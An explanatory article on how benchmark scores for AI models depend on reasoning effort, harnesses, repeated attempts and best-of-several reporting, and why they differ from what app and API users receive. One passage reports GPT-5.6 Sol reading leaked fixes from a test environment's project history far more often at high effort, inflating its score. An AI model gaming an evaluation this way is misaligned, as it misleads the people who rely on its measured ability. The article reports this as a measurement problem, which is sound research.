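# Maximum-effort benchmark scores and the performance of AI models in production

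## What a benchmark score measures and what users receive

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies that develop large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, investors and safety researchers use those scores to compare models and follow progress. The published scores often come from tests run under favourable conditions, with a lot of computing per answer, carefully chosen software around the model and sometimes no safety filters. Most people use the model, or a smaller one with a similar name, in an app with ordinary settings and the filters on, where it may perform worse and occasionally performs better.

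A headline score is the benchmark figure that a developer puts in its announcement or main results table. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra contains dozens, including 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. The production model is the model as users reach it in an app or through an API (the interface other programs use to call it), with its default settings, instructions, tools and safeguards. Safeguards here are classifiers and other controls outside the model that block, divert or limit some requests.

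### From answers to a score

GPQA Diamond is a simple example of how a benchmark score is produced. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, notes that only the questions and their four answer options stay the same from one tester to the next. The tester writes a prompt template, which wraps instructions around each question, and chooses sampling parameters such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. The tester then sends the request through an API, and a small program searches the reply for a letter and compares it with the answer key. A correct letter earns one point and anything else earns nothing. Each question is worth about half a percentage point of the final score. Testers usually repeat the whole run 8 to 32 times and average the results.

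The four code libraries that Epoch AI compared each used a different prompt template, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, a model whose trained parameters OpenAI has published, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread could be due to chance. If a model has a 77% chance of correctly answering each of 198 independent questions, the standard error of a single run is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points.

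Other benchmarks give the model a job with many steps, such as fixing a bug in a codebase. These need a harness, which is software that gives the model instructions and tools and controls what it remembers between steps. Hardware and time limits also affect scores. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it has not measured the effect formally.

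A score therefore belongs to a configuration, which is the full set of choices behind it, including the model version, the harness, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the reasoning effort. Reasoning effort is a setting, often ranging from none or low to max, that controls how much a model reasons before and while it answers. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style tasks for AI agents, treats each effort setting of the same model as a separate configuration. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on designing AI algorithms, compared 29 combinations of model, harness and effort, and the best was Claude Opus 5 at medium effort. The model's name alone would not have been enough to reproduce that result. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) calls for still more detail, including the limit on answer length and the rule for extracting the answer.

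A model does not always run at the effort setting a tester requests. In one of Epoch AI's tests, the requests passed through an intermediary service, and the effort setting never properly reached one of the companies hosting gpt-oss. The model performed the same at all three effort levels.

### One question, in a test and in a chat app

In a test run at maximum effort, meaning the highest reasoning-effort setting the tester tries, the test program pastes a question, such as a chemistry question from GPQA Diamond, into its template. The template in OpenAI's public evaluation library includes instructions to think step by step and end with a line giving one letter. For reasoning models, it adds no system prompt, the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation. The request names an exact model, here GPT-6 Astra. The model then reasons for as long as the limit on tokens (the word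 fragments in which it reads and writes) allows. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs a limit above 32,000 tokens for a proper GPQA run. If the connection fails, the tester can send the question again. OpenAI publishes "the maximum at any effort", so a headline score can come from a lower setting if that setting scored higher.

A person on ChatGPT's free plan who pasted the same question into the app in late October 2026, without changing any settings, would not have received an answer from Astra. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free accounts ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of its family. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* instead list GPT-6 Luna, with a rollout from 8 October. These sources leave it unclear which model free users had, and the results table for Astra has no column for any Luna model. Subscribers who picked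 "GPT-6" from the menu got GPT-6 Sol at every thinking level from Instant to Extra High. Only the Pro level ran on Astra, and the Plus plan did not include that level in ordinary chat.

The effort level differs from the benchmark run, as does the model. A free user gets a quick answer by default and has to select "Think" for a harder question. ChatGPT also has its own system prompt, and the user has probably not asked for a single letter on the last line, so the reply may discuss two options without a final choice. Earlier messages in the conversation can also affect the answer. Tools can help the user, since an app that searches the web may find a fact that the model would otherwise have to recall.

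OpenAI's safeguards include real-time checks on some biological and cybersecurity requests. OpenAI acknowledges that these occasionally affect legitimate requests, so the app could refuse a question about a pathogen that the model would answer in a test with the checks off. ChatGPT may also switch subscribers to another model after they use up an allowance. Testers typically average the scores of many answers, which does not raise the expected score but hides how much single answers vary. A user typically reads one answer and has no answer key to check it against.

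Developers who call a model through the API can get closer to benchmark conditions, because they choose the exact model and can raise the effort themselves. Many will leave the effort at its default, which OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists as medium for GPT-6.1 Sol, on a scale from low to max.

### Defining the gap

Let R be the headline score on some benchmark, and let S(c) be the average score over many runs of the same benchmark under configuration c. The configuration includes the model, so S(c) covers the case where a product answers with Luna instead of Astra. Give each configuration a weight w(c), the share of use that falls to it, with the weights adding up to 1. What users receive, on average, is

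U = Σ w(c) × S(c)

and the gap is R − U, in percentage points. The weights take some care. Counting messages gives heavy users more influence on U than counting people does, and neither choice is wrong.

The gap also varies by benchmark. In OpenAI's results table, replacing GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol lowers the score by 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond, where both models are close to the maximum, and by 42.2 points on Terminal-Bench Science, from 64.6% to 22.4%. A user with easy questions may get almost equally good answers from the weaker model.

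If c* is the configuration behind the headline score, the gap splits into two parts:

R − U = [R − S(c*)] + [S(c*) − U]

The first bracket is the part of the published score that is due to luck. It averages zero for an honest single run and is positive when a developer reports the best of several noisy runs. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the run, the harness and the checkpoint (one saved version of a model's trained parameters). On GPQA, at least, this part looks small. Epoch AI reran the benchmark on leading models released between 2023 and 2025, and most developers' reported scores were close to its own. A large gap can therefore exist even if nobody published a false number. It then comes from the second bracket, the difference between the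 tested configuration and the ones people use.

Dividing that distance among its causes is harder than it looks, because the causes interact. The figures in this table are invented to show the problem:

| | Tuned harness | Plain harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum effort | 80% | 60% |
| Default effort | 65% | 55% |

Suppose the developer reports 80% and users get 55%, a gap of 25 points. If we lower the effort first, the score drops by 15 points, and switching to the plain harness then lowers it by another 10. If we switch the harness first, the score drops by 20 points, and lowering the effort accounts for the other 5. Effort therefore explains either 15 points or 5, depending on the order, and both answers are correct. The Shapley value, a standard remedy from game theory, averages each cause's effect over every possible order, which here gives 10 points to effort and 15 to the harness. But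 calculating it requires a score for every combination of causes, which means 128 scores for seven causes that are each either on or off. An experiment that varies only effort measures its effect with one harness on one benchmark, and the result may not carry over to another product.

Tests show that a model's score can depend on both the effort setting and the harness. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, accuracy rose smoothly with effort on eight benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. On coding tasks, which the model attempted in three different harnesses, more effort always produced longer runs, but accuracy tracked effort only loosely, with plateaus and dips at the middle settings. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a case in which the harness changed the ranking of models. On τ-bench, in which a model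 serves a simulated user, changing only the harness shifted one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet in one harness and came last of three models in another. The comparison used 15 tasks per combination of model and harness, with one attempt at each, so the size of the shift is a rough estimate.

The gap can also be negative when a test restricts the model in ways that customers do not face. OpenAI's table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5% on a test of writing exploits for recent browser vulnerabilities. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the score to a limit of 300 turns, which customers would not face. With fewer limits, the model scored 11.5%. That would put the gap near minus 6 points, but OpenAI also told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level it does not sell for Sol. The true figure for customers may lie between the two. The puzzle-game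 benchmark ARC-AGI-3 provides a clearer example. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that settings from OpenAI's own products raised Sol's score well above the result with the official harness.

### Contamination and unrepresentative tasks

Two other problems make benchmark scores poor guides to a model's usefulness, and people often confuse them with the gap. One is contamination, where the training data includes test questions or their answers. A contaminated model can score well by recalling memorised answers, and it retains those answers whether it runs in a laboratory or in an app. If they add the same number of points to every S(c), they raise R and U equally and leave R − U unchanged. The gap could therefore be zero even though both R and U overstate the model's ability.

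OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen old software vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new version of the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version. The new set may be harder, so the drop is not a measure of contamination. OpenAI notes that some of the new vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

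The separation is not perfect, because effort can affect how much a model benefits from a leak. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks whose files could include the project's history, and with it the correct fix. This leak was in the test environment rather than the training data, but the effect is similar. The model read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh, the second-highest setting. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of the apparent benefit of higher effort therefore probably came from looking up the answer.

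Benchmark tasks also differ from the work people want done. Even if a company served every customer the exact configuration behind its headline scores, the model might still do badly at jobs that no benchmark covers. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) attribute this to benchmarks favouring tasks that are easy to grade and to developers sometimes training models towards them. Real work also requires gathering context that a benchmark question supplies. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models that November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two at the top of its benchmark index.

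## How reasoning effort changes scores

Reasoning effort is the easiest part of a configuration to change, because a developer only has to edit one word in a request. At higher effort, the same model works longer and costs more. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has five effort levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max) and defaults to high, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

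### What the setting does

Language models write one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. A reasoning model can therefore build on intermediate results, try another method or correct a mistake before it gives the answer that the user sees. Higher effort usually makes this reasoning longer, but the setting doesn't specify a fixed number of tokens, so the length still depends on the problem and the model.

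The same effort setting can produce very different token counts across models and tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one model sold in two forms. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners. On the proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos 5 used about 42,000 tokens per attempt at low effort and 100,000 at xhigh. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Low logical reasoning performance of GPT-5.2 at medium and high reasoning effort*, reports that GPT-5.1 averaged 1,865 tokens at low and 6,731 at high on logic puzzles about family trees with 64 members. On these very different tests, Mythos 5 at low effort wrote about six times as much as GPT-5.1 did at high effort. A user can infer little from "low" except that the model will probably write less than it would at "high"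 on the same task.

The same effort label can also mean different amounts of reasoning in different versions of a model. Bray (2026), in *Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5*, compared the two models in 57 runs for the software company Firecrawl. Fable 5.1 used more output tokens at every effort level, with ratios of 1.37 at low, 1.12 at high and 1.30 at max. The runs cost $26 in total, so the exact ratios may not hold on larger jobs. A customer who switched to the new version without changing the effort setting would still have bought more reasoning than before.

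Effort can also affect how a model uses tools. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the leaked fixes far more often at xhigh effort than at low. With each extra tool call, the model takes in the whole conversation so far again, although developers charge less for text it has recently processed.

The price of a response can rise steeply at the highest effort levels. The programmer Simon Willison, who asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at xhigh and 88.71 cents at max. Developers bill reasoning as output, and at this model's rate of $40 per million output tokens, the max drawing took roughly 22,000 tokens and the high drawing fewer than 3,000. These are single drawings, and another try could cost more or less. On CursorBench, a set of coding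 tasks, the range for Claude Opus 5 is proportionally narrower, from about $2.50 a task at the lowest level to about $8 at the highest, according to *Opus 5 Does Fable 5's Job for Half the Price* (2026).

Long runs can also exceed time limits. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, some answers took longer than the one hour its public API allows, so outside developers cannot reproduce that score. Time limits in the harness can lower a score, so a model that scores worse at higher effort may have run out of time. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, Anthropic found that at xhigh effort one harness had 2.7 times as many timeouts as another because of the way it waited for commands to finish.

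### One attempt or several

Longer reasoning is only one way to use more computation on a question. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) covers four families of methods. The first lengthens the chain of thought, the working notes within one attempt, which is mainly what an effort setting does. In multi-turn correction, the model revises its answer over several rounds. Tree search explores different continuations of a partial solution. In parallel sampling, the model attempts the whole question several times without seeing its other attempts. Computation is sequential when each step builds on the last and parallel when the attempts run side by side. The methods can be combined, for example by sampling ten attempts at maximum effort.

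A model can keep working in sequence well past the amount of text it can take in at once. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Anthropic let Mythos 5 use up to 10 million tokens per question. The software condensed the earlier work whenever the text reached 200,000 tokens. With this budget and maximum effort, the model scored 88.0%.

Parallel attempts need a rule for turning several answers into one. Majority voting picks the most common answer, which works well when correct attempts agree and wrong ones differ. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of three independent attempts is then right 64.8% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its chances to 35.2%, because it amplifies whichever answer the model gives more often. Voting is also hard to apply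 to a computer program or an essay, since two attempts will rarely match.

In those cases, a judge, which may be another model or an automatic test, can select the attempt that looks best. The result depends on how well the judge identifies good answers. A perfect judge selects a correct attempt whenever there is one, while a judge that chooses at random does no better on average than a single attempt.

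The most generous rule counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. A tester could estimate it by making exactly k attempts, but it is more precise to make a larger number n, count the successes c, and ask how often a random group of k attempts would include at least one of them. There are C(n, k) possible groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of these, C(n−c, k) contain only failures. Hence

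pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model solved a task in 3 of 10 attempts, then for k = 4 there are C(10, 4) = 210 possible groups of four attempts, and C(7, 4) = 35 of them contain only failures. The estimated chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 35/210, or 83%, compared with 30% for one attempt. The tester then averages these estimates over all the tasks in the benchmark.

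The formula based on groups is right on average, as long as the attempts at a task are independent. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ gives 76%, but it treats the observed rate of 30% as the model's true rate, which ten attempts measure only roughly. The resulting errors do not cancel out, so the simpler formula is too low on average.

The 83% in this example is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with good automatic tests can run the model four times, pay for all four attempts and keep the version that passes. Someone with a medical question has no such test and might get one correct answer and three wrong ones with no way to tell which is correct, so the single-attempt score is the better guide for them.

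### Why repeated attempts add less than they seem to

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out the logic of a compiled program without its source code. The headline score, shown in the announcement's results table, is the stricter single-attempt figure.

If Astra had an 88% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would fail all four attempts on about 0.02% of tasks (0.12⁴). It actually left 0.8% unsolved, around 40 times as many. The gap in percentage points is much larger for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt. The same calculation gives 96.2% within four attempts, but it reached only 68.7%.

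The calculation goes wrong because the tasks are not equally hard. A model that always solves half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest would score 50% whether it had one attempt or a thousand. Real benchmarks are less extreme, but repetition still helps mainly on tasks that the model sometimes solves. Raising the average chance of failure to the fourth power ignores the tasks that the model can never solve. With three more attempts, Sol solved about 29% of the tasks it would miss on a first try, and Astra solved about 93%. Astra's first-try misses were mostly bad luck, whereas many of the tasks Sol missed seem to have been beyond it at the settings OpenAI used.

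Toolathlon is a benchmark of 108 office and web tasks. Anthropic ran each task three times at maximum effort and reported the share of tasks the model completed at least once and the share it completed every time. Mythos 5 completed 72 tasks (66.7%) at least once and 63 (58.3%) every time, so its outcome varied on only 9 tasks. It failed the other 36 in all three runs. Anthropic estimates that roughly a quarter of the benchmark's tasks are impossible as published, which would account for most of those failures. The much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 59 tasks at least once and 31 every time. Its outcome varied on 28 tasks, so a user of that model had more to gain from trying again.

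In another version of the BrowseComp test, Anthropic let several copies of Mythos 5 work on the same question and exchange messages, with every copy at maximum effort. A team of ten scored 4.2 points more than a single copy with a 10-million-token limit. The team used more tokens but, by Anthropic's estimate, took less than half as long. The best arrangement, in which a lead copy could start helpers and keep working itself, reached 93.3%. Because the lead submits one final answer, this score, unlike pass@k, does not need an answer key to choose among attempts. An ordinary user would still need the same software and budget to get it. On the easier questions, the typical team was slower than a single copy because coordination took more time than parallel work saved.

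### Scores at each effort level

A score-by-effort curve shows how a benchmark score changes with reasoning effort when everything else stays the same. Fable 5's curve is steep on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from Cognition. In each task, an agent receives a copy of an open-source project and a description of one issue, then writes a patch without human help. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, a patch passes if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would insist on in code review, and a separate score also accounts for quality. The Diamond subset contains the 50 hardest of the 150 tasks.

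Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores 29.3% on Diamond at xhigh effort, with a pass rate of 30.2%. It shows the full effort curve only as a chart. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's commentary on the system card, reads the chart as about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max. A customer using low effort would then get well under half of the top result. Nearly all of the 19-point rise seems to happen by xhigh. Going from xhigh to max adds 0.7 points if the chart shows pass rates and 1.6 if it shows scores, and with five attempts at each of 50 tasks, either difference could be due to chance.

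SWE-Test has fewer runs but reports every outcome. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, measure a skill that people need when they look for security flaws. The model reads the source code of a real program and has to construct an input that makes the program take one particular branch, a path that the program follows only when some condition holds. In the version with feedback, the model can check how close each attempt comes. In the version without feedback, which the researchers call open-loop, it has to work from the code alone. They ran the Chinese model GLM-5.1 in the Claude Code harness at three effort levels, with one attempt at each of 60 tasks:

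| Effort | Solved with feedback | Solved without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 (25.0%) | 4 (6.7%) |
| Medium | 17 (28.3%) | 2 (3.3%) |
| High | 23 (38.3%) | 11 (18.3%) |

High effort did best in both versions, but with 60 attempts, a pass rate near 30% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. With feedback, the number of runs that reached the right part of the program but did not meet the condition fell from 32 at low effort to 23 at high effort. The number that never reached that part barely changed, from 13 to 14. More effort seems to have helped GLM-5.1 work out the exact input once it knew where in the code to look.

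Shi and colleagues used default effort for their main comparison of models, in which GLM-5.1, in the same harness, solved 14 tasks with feedback and 1 without. A developer who advertised the high-effort result would quote 38.3% to users whose default setting gave 23.3%. That is a 15-point gap from one setting, though the margin of error is nearly as wide.

Mythos 5's score on the Mathematical Olympiad barely changes with reasoning effort. Anthropic ran the model ten times on each of the six problems at each effort level, and a panel of three models graded the proofs. The scores were 98.3% at low effort and 99.8% at medium, high and xhigh. Medium effort already scored close to full marks, so the extra tokens used at xhigh produced no measurable gain. Only one attempt was marked down by more than one grader. In that attempt, at low effort, the model proved a restricted case of Problem 6 and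 wrote that it did not have a complete solution.

A flat curve can also mean that the tasks are far too hard. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored 5% to 6% on FrontierCode Diamond at every effort level. Something other than thinking time was limiting its score, so paying for more effort on these tasks would have been a waste. Curves tend to be steepest on moderately hard benchmarks, which contain many problems that a model can solve only with some work. On these benchmarks, a maximum-effort score is also most likely to overstate what users get at their usual settings.

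### When more effort makes results worse

In the open-loop version of SWE-Test, GLM-5.1 solved four tasks at low effort and two at medium. A difference of two tasks in 60 is well within chance, so the halved pass rate is not good evidence that extra reasoning did harm. The much better result at high effort also makes a real decline between low and medium less likely.

Fable 5 got its best result on Vending-Bench at high effort rather than max. In this simulation, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Anthropic tried every effort level, and the best final balance was $5,680.26. The first version of the system card attributed this result to max effort, and Anthropic corrected it two days later. It did not publish the balances for the other levels, so we cannot tell how much worse the model did at max. A simulated year also involves thousands of linked decisions,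 and early luck can carry through to the final balance.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best at medium effort on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a later version of the benchmark. It scored 54.6%, and none of the higher effort levels that Cognition published did better, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. The site also lists medium as the best published level for Opus 5, with 53.4%, but max for GPT-6 Astra. One possible reason is that the benchmark penalises untidy or unnecessary changes, and an agent that works longer has more chances to make them. When OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode, it added an instruction to avoid excessive test files and unrelated cleanup. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, and OpenAI did not test the instruction's effect at each effort level.

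The clearest evidence that longer reasoning can lower performance comes from tasks designed to look for that effect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) first tested standard arithmetic benchmarks, where models stayed accurate as their reasoning grew longer. The researchers then designed five main tasks to find conditions in which accuracy falls, and added 15 safety-related tasks from earlier work. For tasks scored by accuracy, they counted a decline only if it was larger than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Some combinations of task and model met this test, while others improved or stayed flat. These results establish that longer reasoning can make a model worse, but they are little guide to how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for tasks that would show a decline. They also tested tasks on which larger models were known to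 do worse than smaller ones, and found that longer reasoning did little harm there. Too much reasoning therefore seems to cause different mistakes than increasing model size does.

The effect of reasoning can depend on the type of question, even within a single subject. Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, tested two DeepSeek models with reasoning on and off, using 3,000 multiple-choice questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. On questions about the system's rules, reasoning raised accuracy by 6.53 points for one model and 12.20 for the other. On questions about interpreting a particular person's chart, one model lost 3.67 points and the other gained 1.27. Averaging the two kinds of question would have hidden that nearly all the benefit was on the rule questions. An AI model wrote and checked the answer key, so accuracy here means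 agreement with that key. Li and Huang also warn that the reasoning-on and reasoning-off settings may differ in ways other than reasoning.

Developers know that the top effort setting does not always score highest, and they sometimes report results from lower settings. Fable 5's 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from high effort, although max was the standard setting for the system card. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's FrontierCode 2.0 score at xhigh effort and the score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. OpenAI's rule is to report the highest score from any effort level, so its scores can also come from lower settings. A headline score may therefore come from a level that many customers already use, in which case effort does not explain any gap between that score and the performance they see. But picking the highest of several noisy results also inflates the published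 score slightly through luck.

### Whether the leader at maximum effort also leads at medium

Someone who uses a model at medium effort may care more about choosing the right model than about how many points it loses relative to maximum effort. If every model lost the same number of points at lower effort, maximum-effort scores would still rank them correctly.

The order of models at maximum effort sometimes holds at lower effort levels. Anthropic reports that on FrontierCode, Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model in the comparison at any effort level. On CursorBench, Fable 5 scored 72.9% at maximum effort, against 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at its highest published level, and it led at every level except low. Cursor, which makes the benchmark, ran these tests in the harness its customers use, so they are closer to production than most.

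The forum test of family-tree puzzles gave a very different result. Its author compared GPT-5.1 with the newer GPT-5.2 on puzzles of five sizes, from 8 to 128 people. The token counts are averages for the 64-person puzzles only:

| Effort | GPT-5.1 score | GPT-5.1 tokens | GPT-5.2 score | GPT-5.2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 81.5% | 1,865 | 66.0% | 938 |
| Medium | 98.0% | 3,362 | 77.5% | 2,181 |
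| High | 98.0% | 6,731 | 79.0% | 2,070 |
| Xhigh | not tested | | 100.0% | 4,609 |

GPT-5.2's best result was 2 points higher than GPT-5.1's, but at medium effort GPT-5.1 led by more than 20. The scores for each puzzle size move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 puzzles per size, so chance could explain the 2-point gap but hardly the 20-point one. When the author later tried a set with still larger puzzles, the two models were almost level at their top settings, with 96.9% for GPT-5.1 and 96.2% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 dropped to 49.4% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 scored 88.8% at medium.

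The token counts explain part of the reversal. GPT-5.2 wrote much less than GPT-5.1 at the same effort level. It wrote slightly less at high effort than at medium, and its score hardly changed. At xhigh it wrote more than twice as much, and its score jumped, so it was probably stopping too early on the larger puzzles at the lower settings. Brevity is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, though, because on the 64-person puzzles GPT-5.1 at low effort solved 87.5% with 1,865 tokens, while GPT-5.2 at medium solved 77.5% with 2,181. This is one person's test of one narrow skill, and the author noted that GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.1 at matching effort levels on other reasoning benchmarks. Still, it shows that a ranking at maximum effort can be badly wrong for people who use a lower setting.

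Few benchmarks publish enough data for readers to check whether the ranking of models changes with reasoning effort. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page shows each model only at its best-performing effort level, so readers can't see whether the order changes at lower levels. For CursorBench, Epoch AI records each effort level separately, with its cost, token count and number of steps.

Even with all the levels available, comparing one model's medium with another's may not be fair, since the word stands for different amounts of work. A buyer with a fixed budget would do better to compare models at equal cost, which can change the order again. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on the company's combined index of benchmarks. But OpenAI's models make up most of the cost frontier, the set of configurations that no other configuration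 beats on both score and price. GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. For someone waiting for an answer, time may matter more. In OpenAI's simulations of office work on a computer, Astra, the larger model, scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Choosing the smaller model to save time would have been a mistake in that case.

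## Reporting the best of several results

OpenAI's rule for headline scores is to report "the maximum at any effort". The tester runs each benchmark at several effort settings and publishes the highest result, which may come from a different setting on each benchmark. This is easy to confuse with "the score at maximum effort", for which the tester runs the benchmark at the top setting and publishes whatever the result is.

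The two rules give different results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the model's score at every effort level. In the more generous of two harnesses, Astra scored 98.0% at low effort, 98.4% at medium, 99.9% at high, 98.4% at xhigh and 98.6% at max. Its score at maximum effort is 98.6%, and its highest score at any level is 99.9%, the figure in OpenAI's results table. The scores don't rise steadily with effort, so part of the lead at high effort may be luck.

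Even without luck, a table of maximums can describe a model that nobody can use at any one setting. Suppose these invented scores are averages over so many runs that they contain no noise:

| | High effort | Max effort | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| Benchmark B | 60% | 66% | 66% |
| Average | 70% | 71.5% | 73% |

To get both published scores, a customer would have to switch settings between jobs and know in advance which setting suits each job.

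### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions at five effort levels, and the model's true score is 60% at every level. The standard error of each result is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. Results of 54%, 58%, 60%, 62% and 66% would be typical, and the developer would publish the highest, 66%.

Although each of the five results is right on average, the highest of five independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 4.9 points, the published score will be about 1.16 × 4.9 = 5.7 points too high on average. This is selection bias, which arises when someone reports the best of several noisy results as if it were the only one.

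In practice the errors are rarely independent, because the model answers the same questions at every setting. If the 100 questions happen to be easy, all five scores are too high together. This shared error doesn't help any setting to win, so picking the highest score adds nothing to it. Only the part of the error that differs between settings matters. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is

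1.16 × 4.9 × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the excess falls to about 2.8 points. More questions reduce it further:

| Questions | Standard error | Excess, independent errors | Excess, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,600 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the excess. Averaging repeated runs also reduces it. If each question is equally hard at every setting, errors differ between settings only because of chance in the individual runs, and averaging 16 runs per setting would cut the 2.8 points to 0.7. Trying more settings increases the excess slowly, with a multiplier of 1.16 for five settings, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

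Now suppose max effort really does score 70% and the other four levels 60%. With a correlation of 0.75, max effort comes first almost every time, and its published score is right on average. A customer who pays for max effort gets the 10-point advantage. Most published leads probably contain some real advantage and some luck. Separating them takes a second run of each setting, because only a real advantage tends to reappear.

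The same bias affects leaderboards, where readers pick out the top model instead of the top setting. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and recorded how much higher the top model scored on the sample than on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average difference to account for the larger number of tasks in the full benchmark. Because every model is scored on the same sample, the method accounts for correlated errors.

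The estimated excess for the top score ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two systems shared first place with 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To test their correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The top score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. The correction accounts for luck in which tasks a benchmark contains, but not for variation between runs or a developer's choice of which runs to submit.

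### The changes to GPT-6 Astra's launch figures

OpenAI published its announcement of Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with some different scores. It first blamed a bug in its publishing system and then an internet outage. Later it told Forlini that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

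Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed more than once. The last column of this table comes from a later copy of OpenAI's announcement. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The new ExploitBench is the version OpenAI built from recent vulnerabilities.

| Figure | First version | After relaunch | 4 September | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
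| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| New ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

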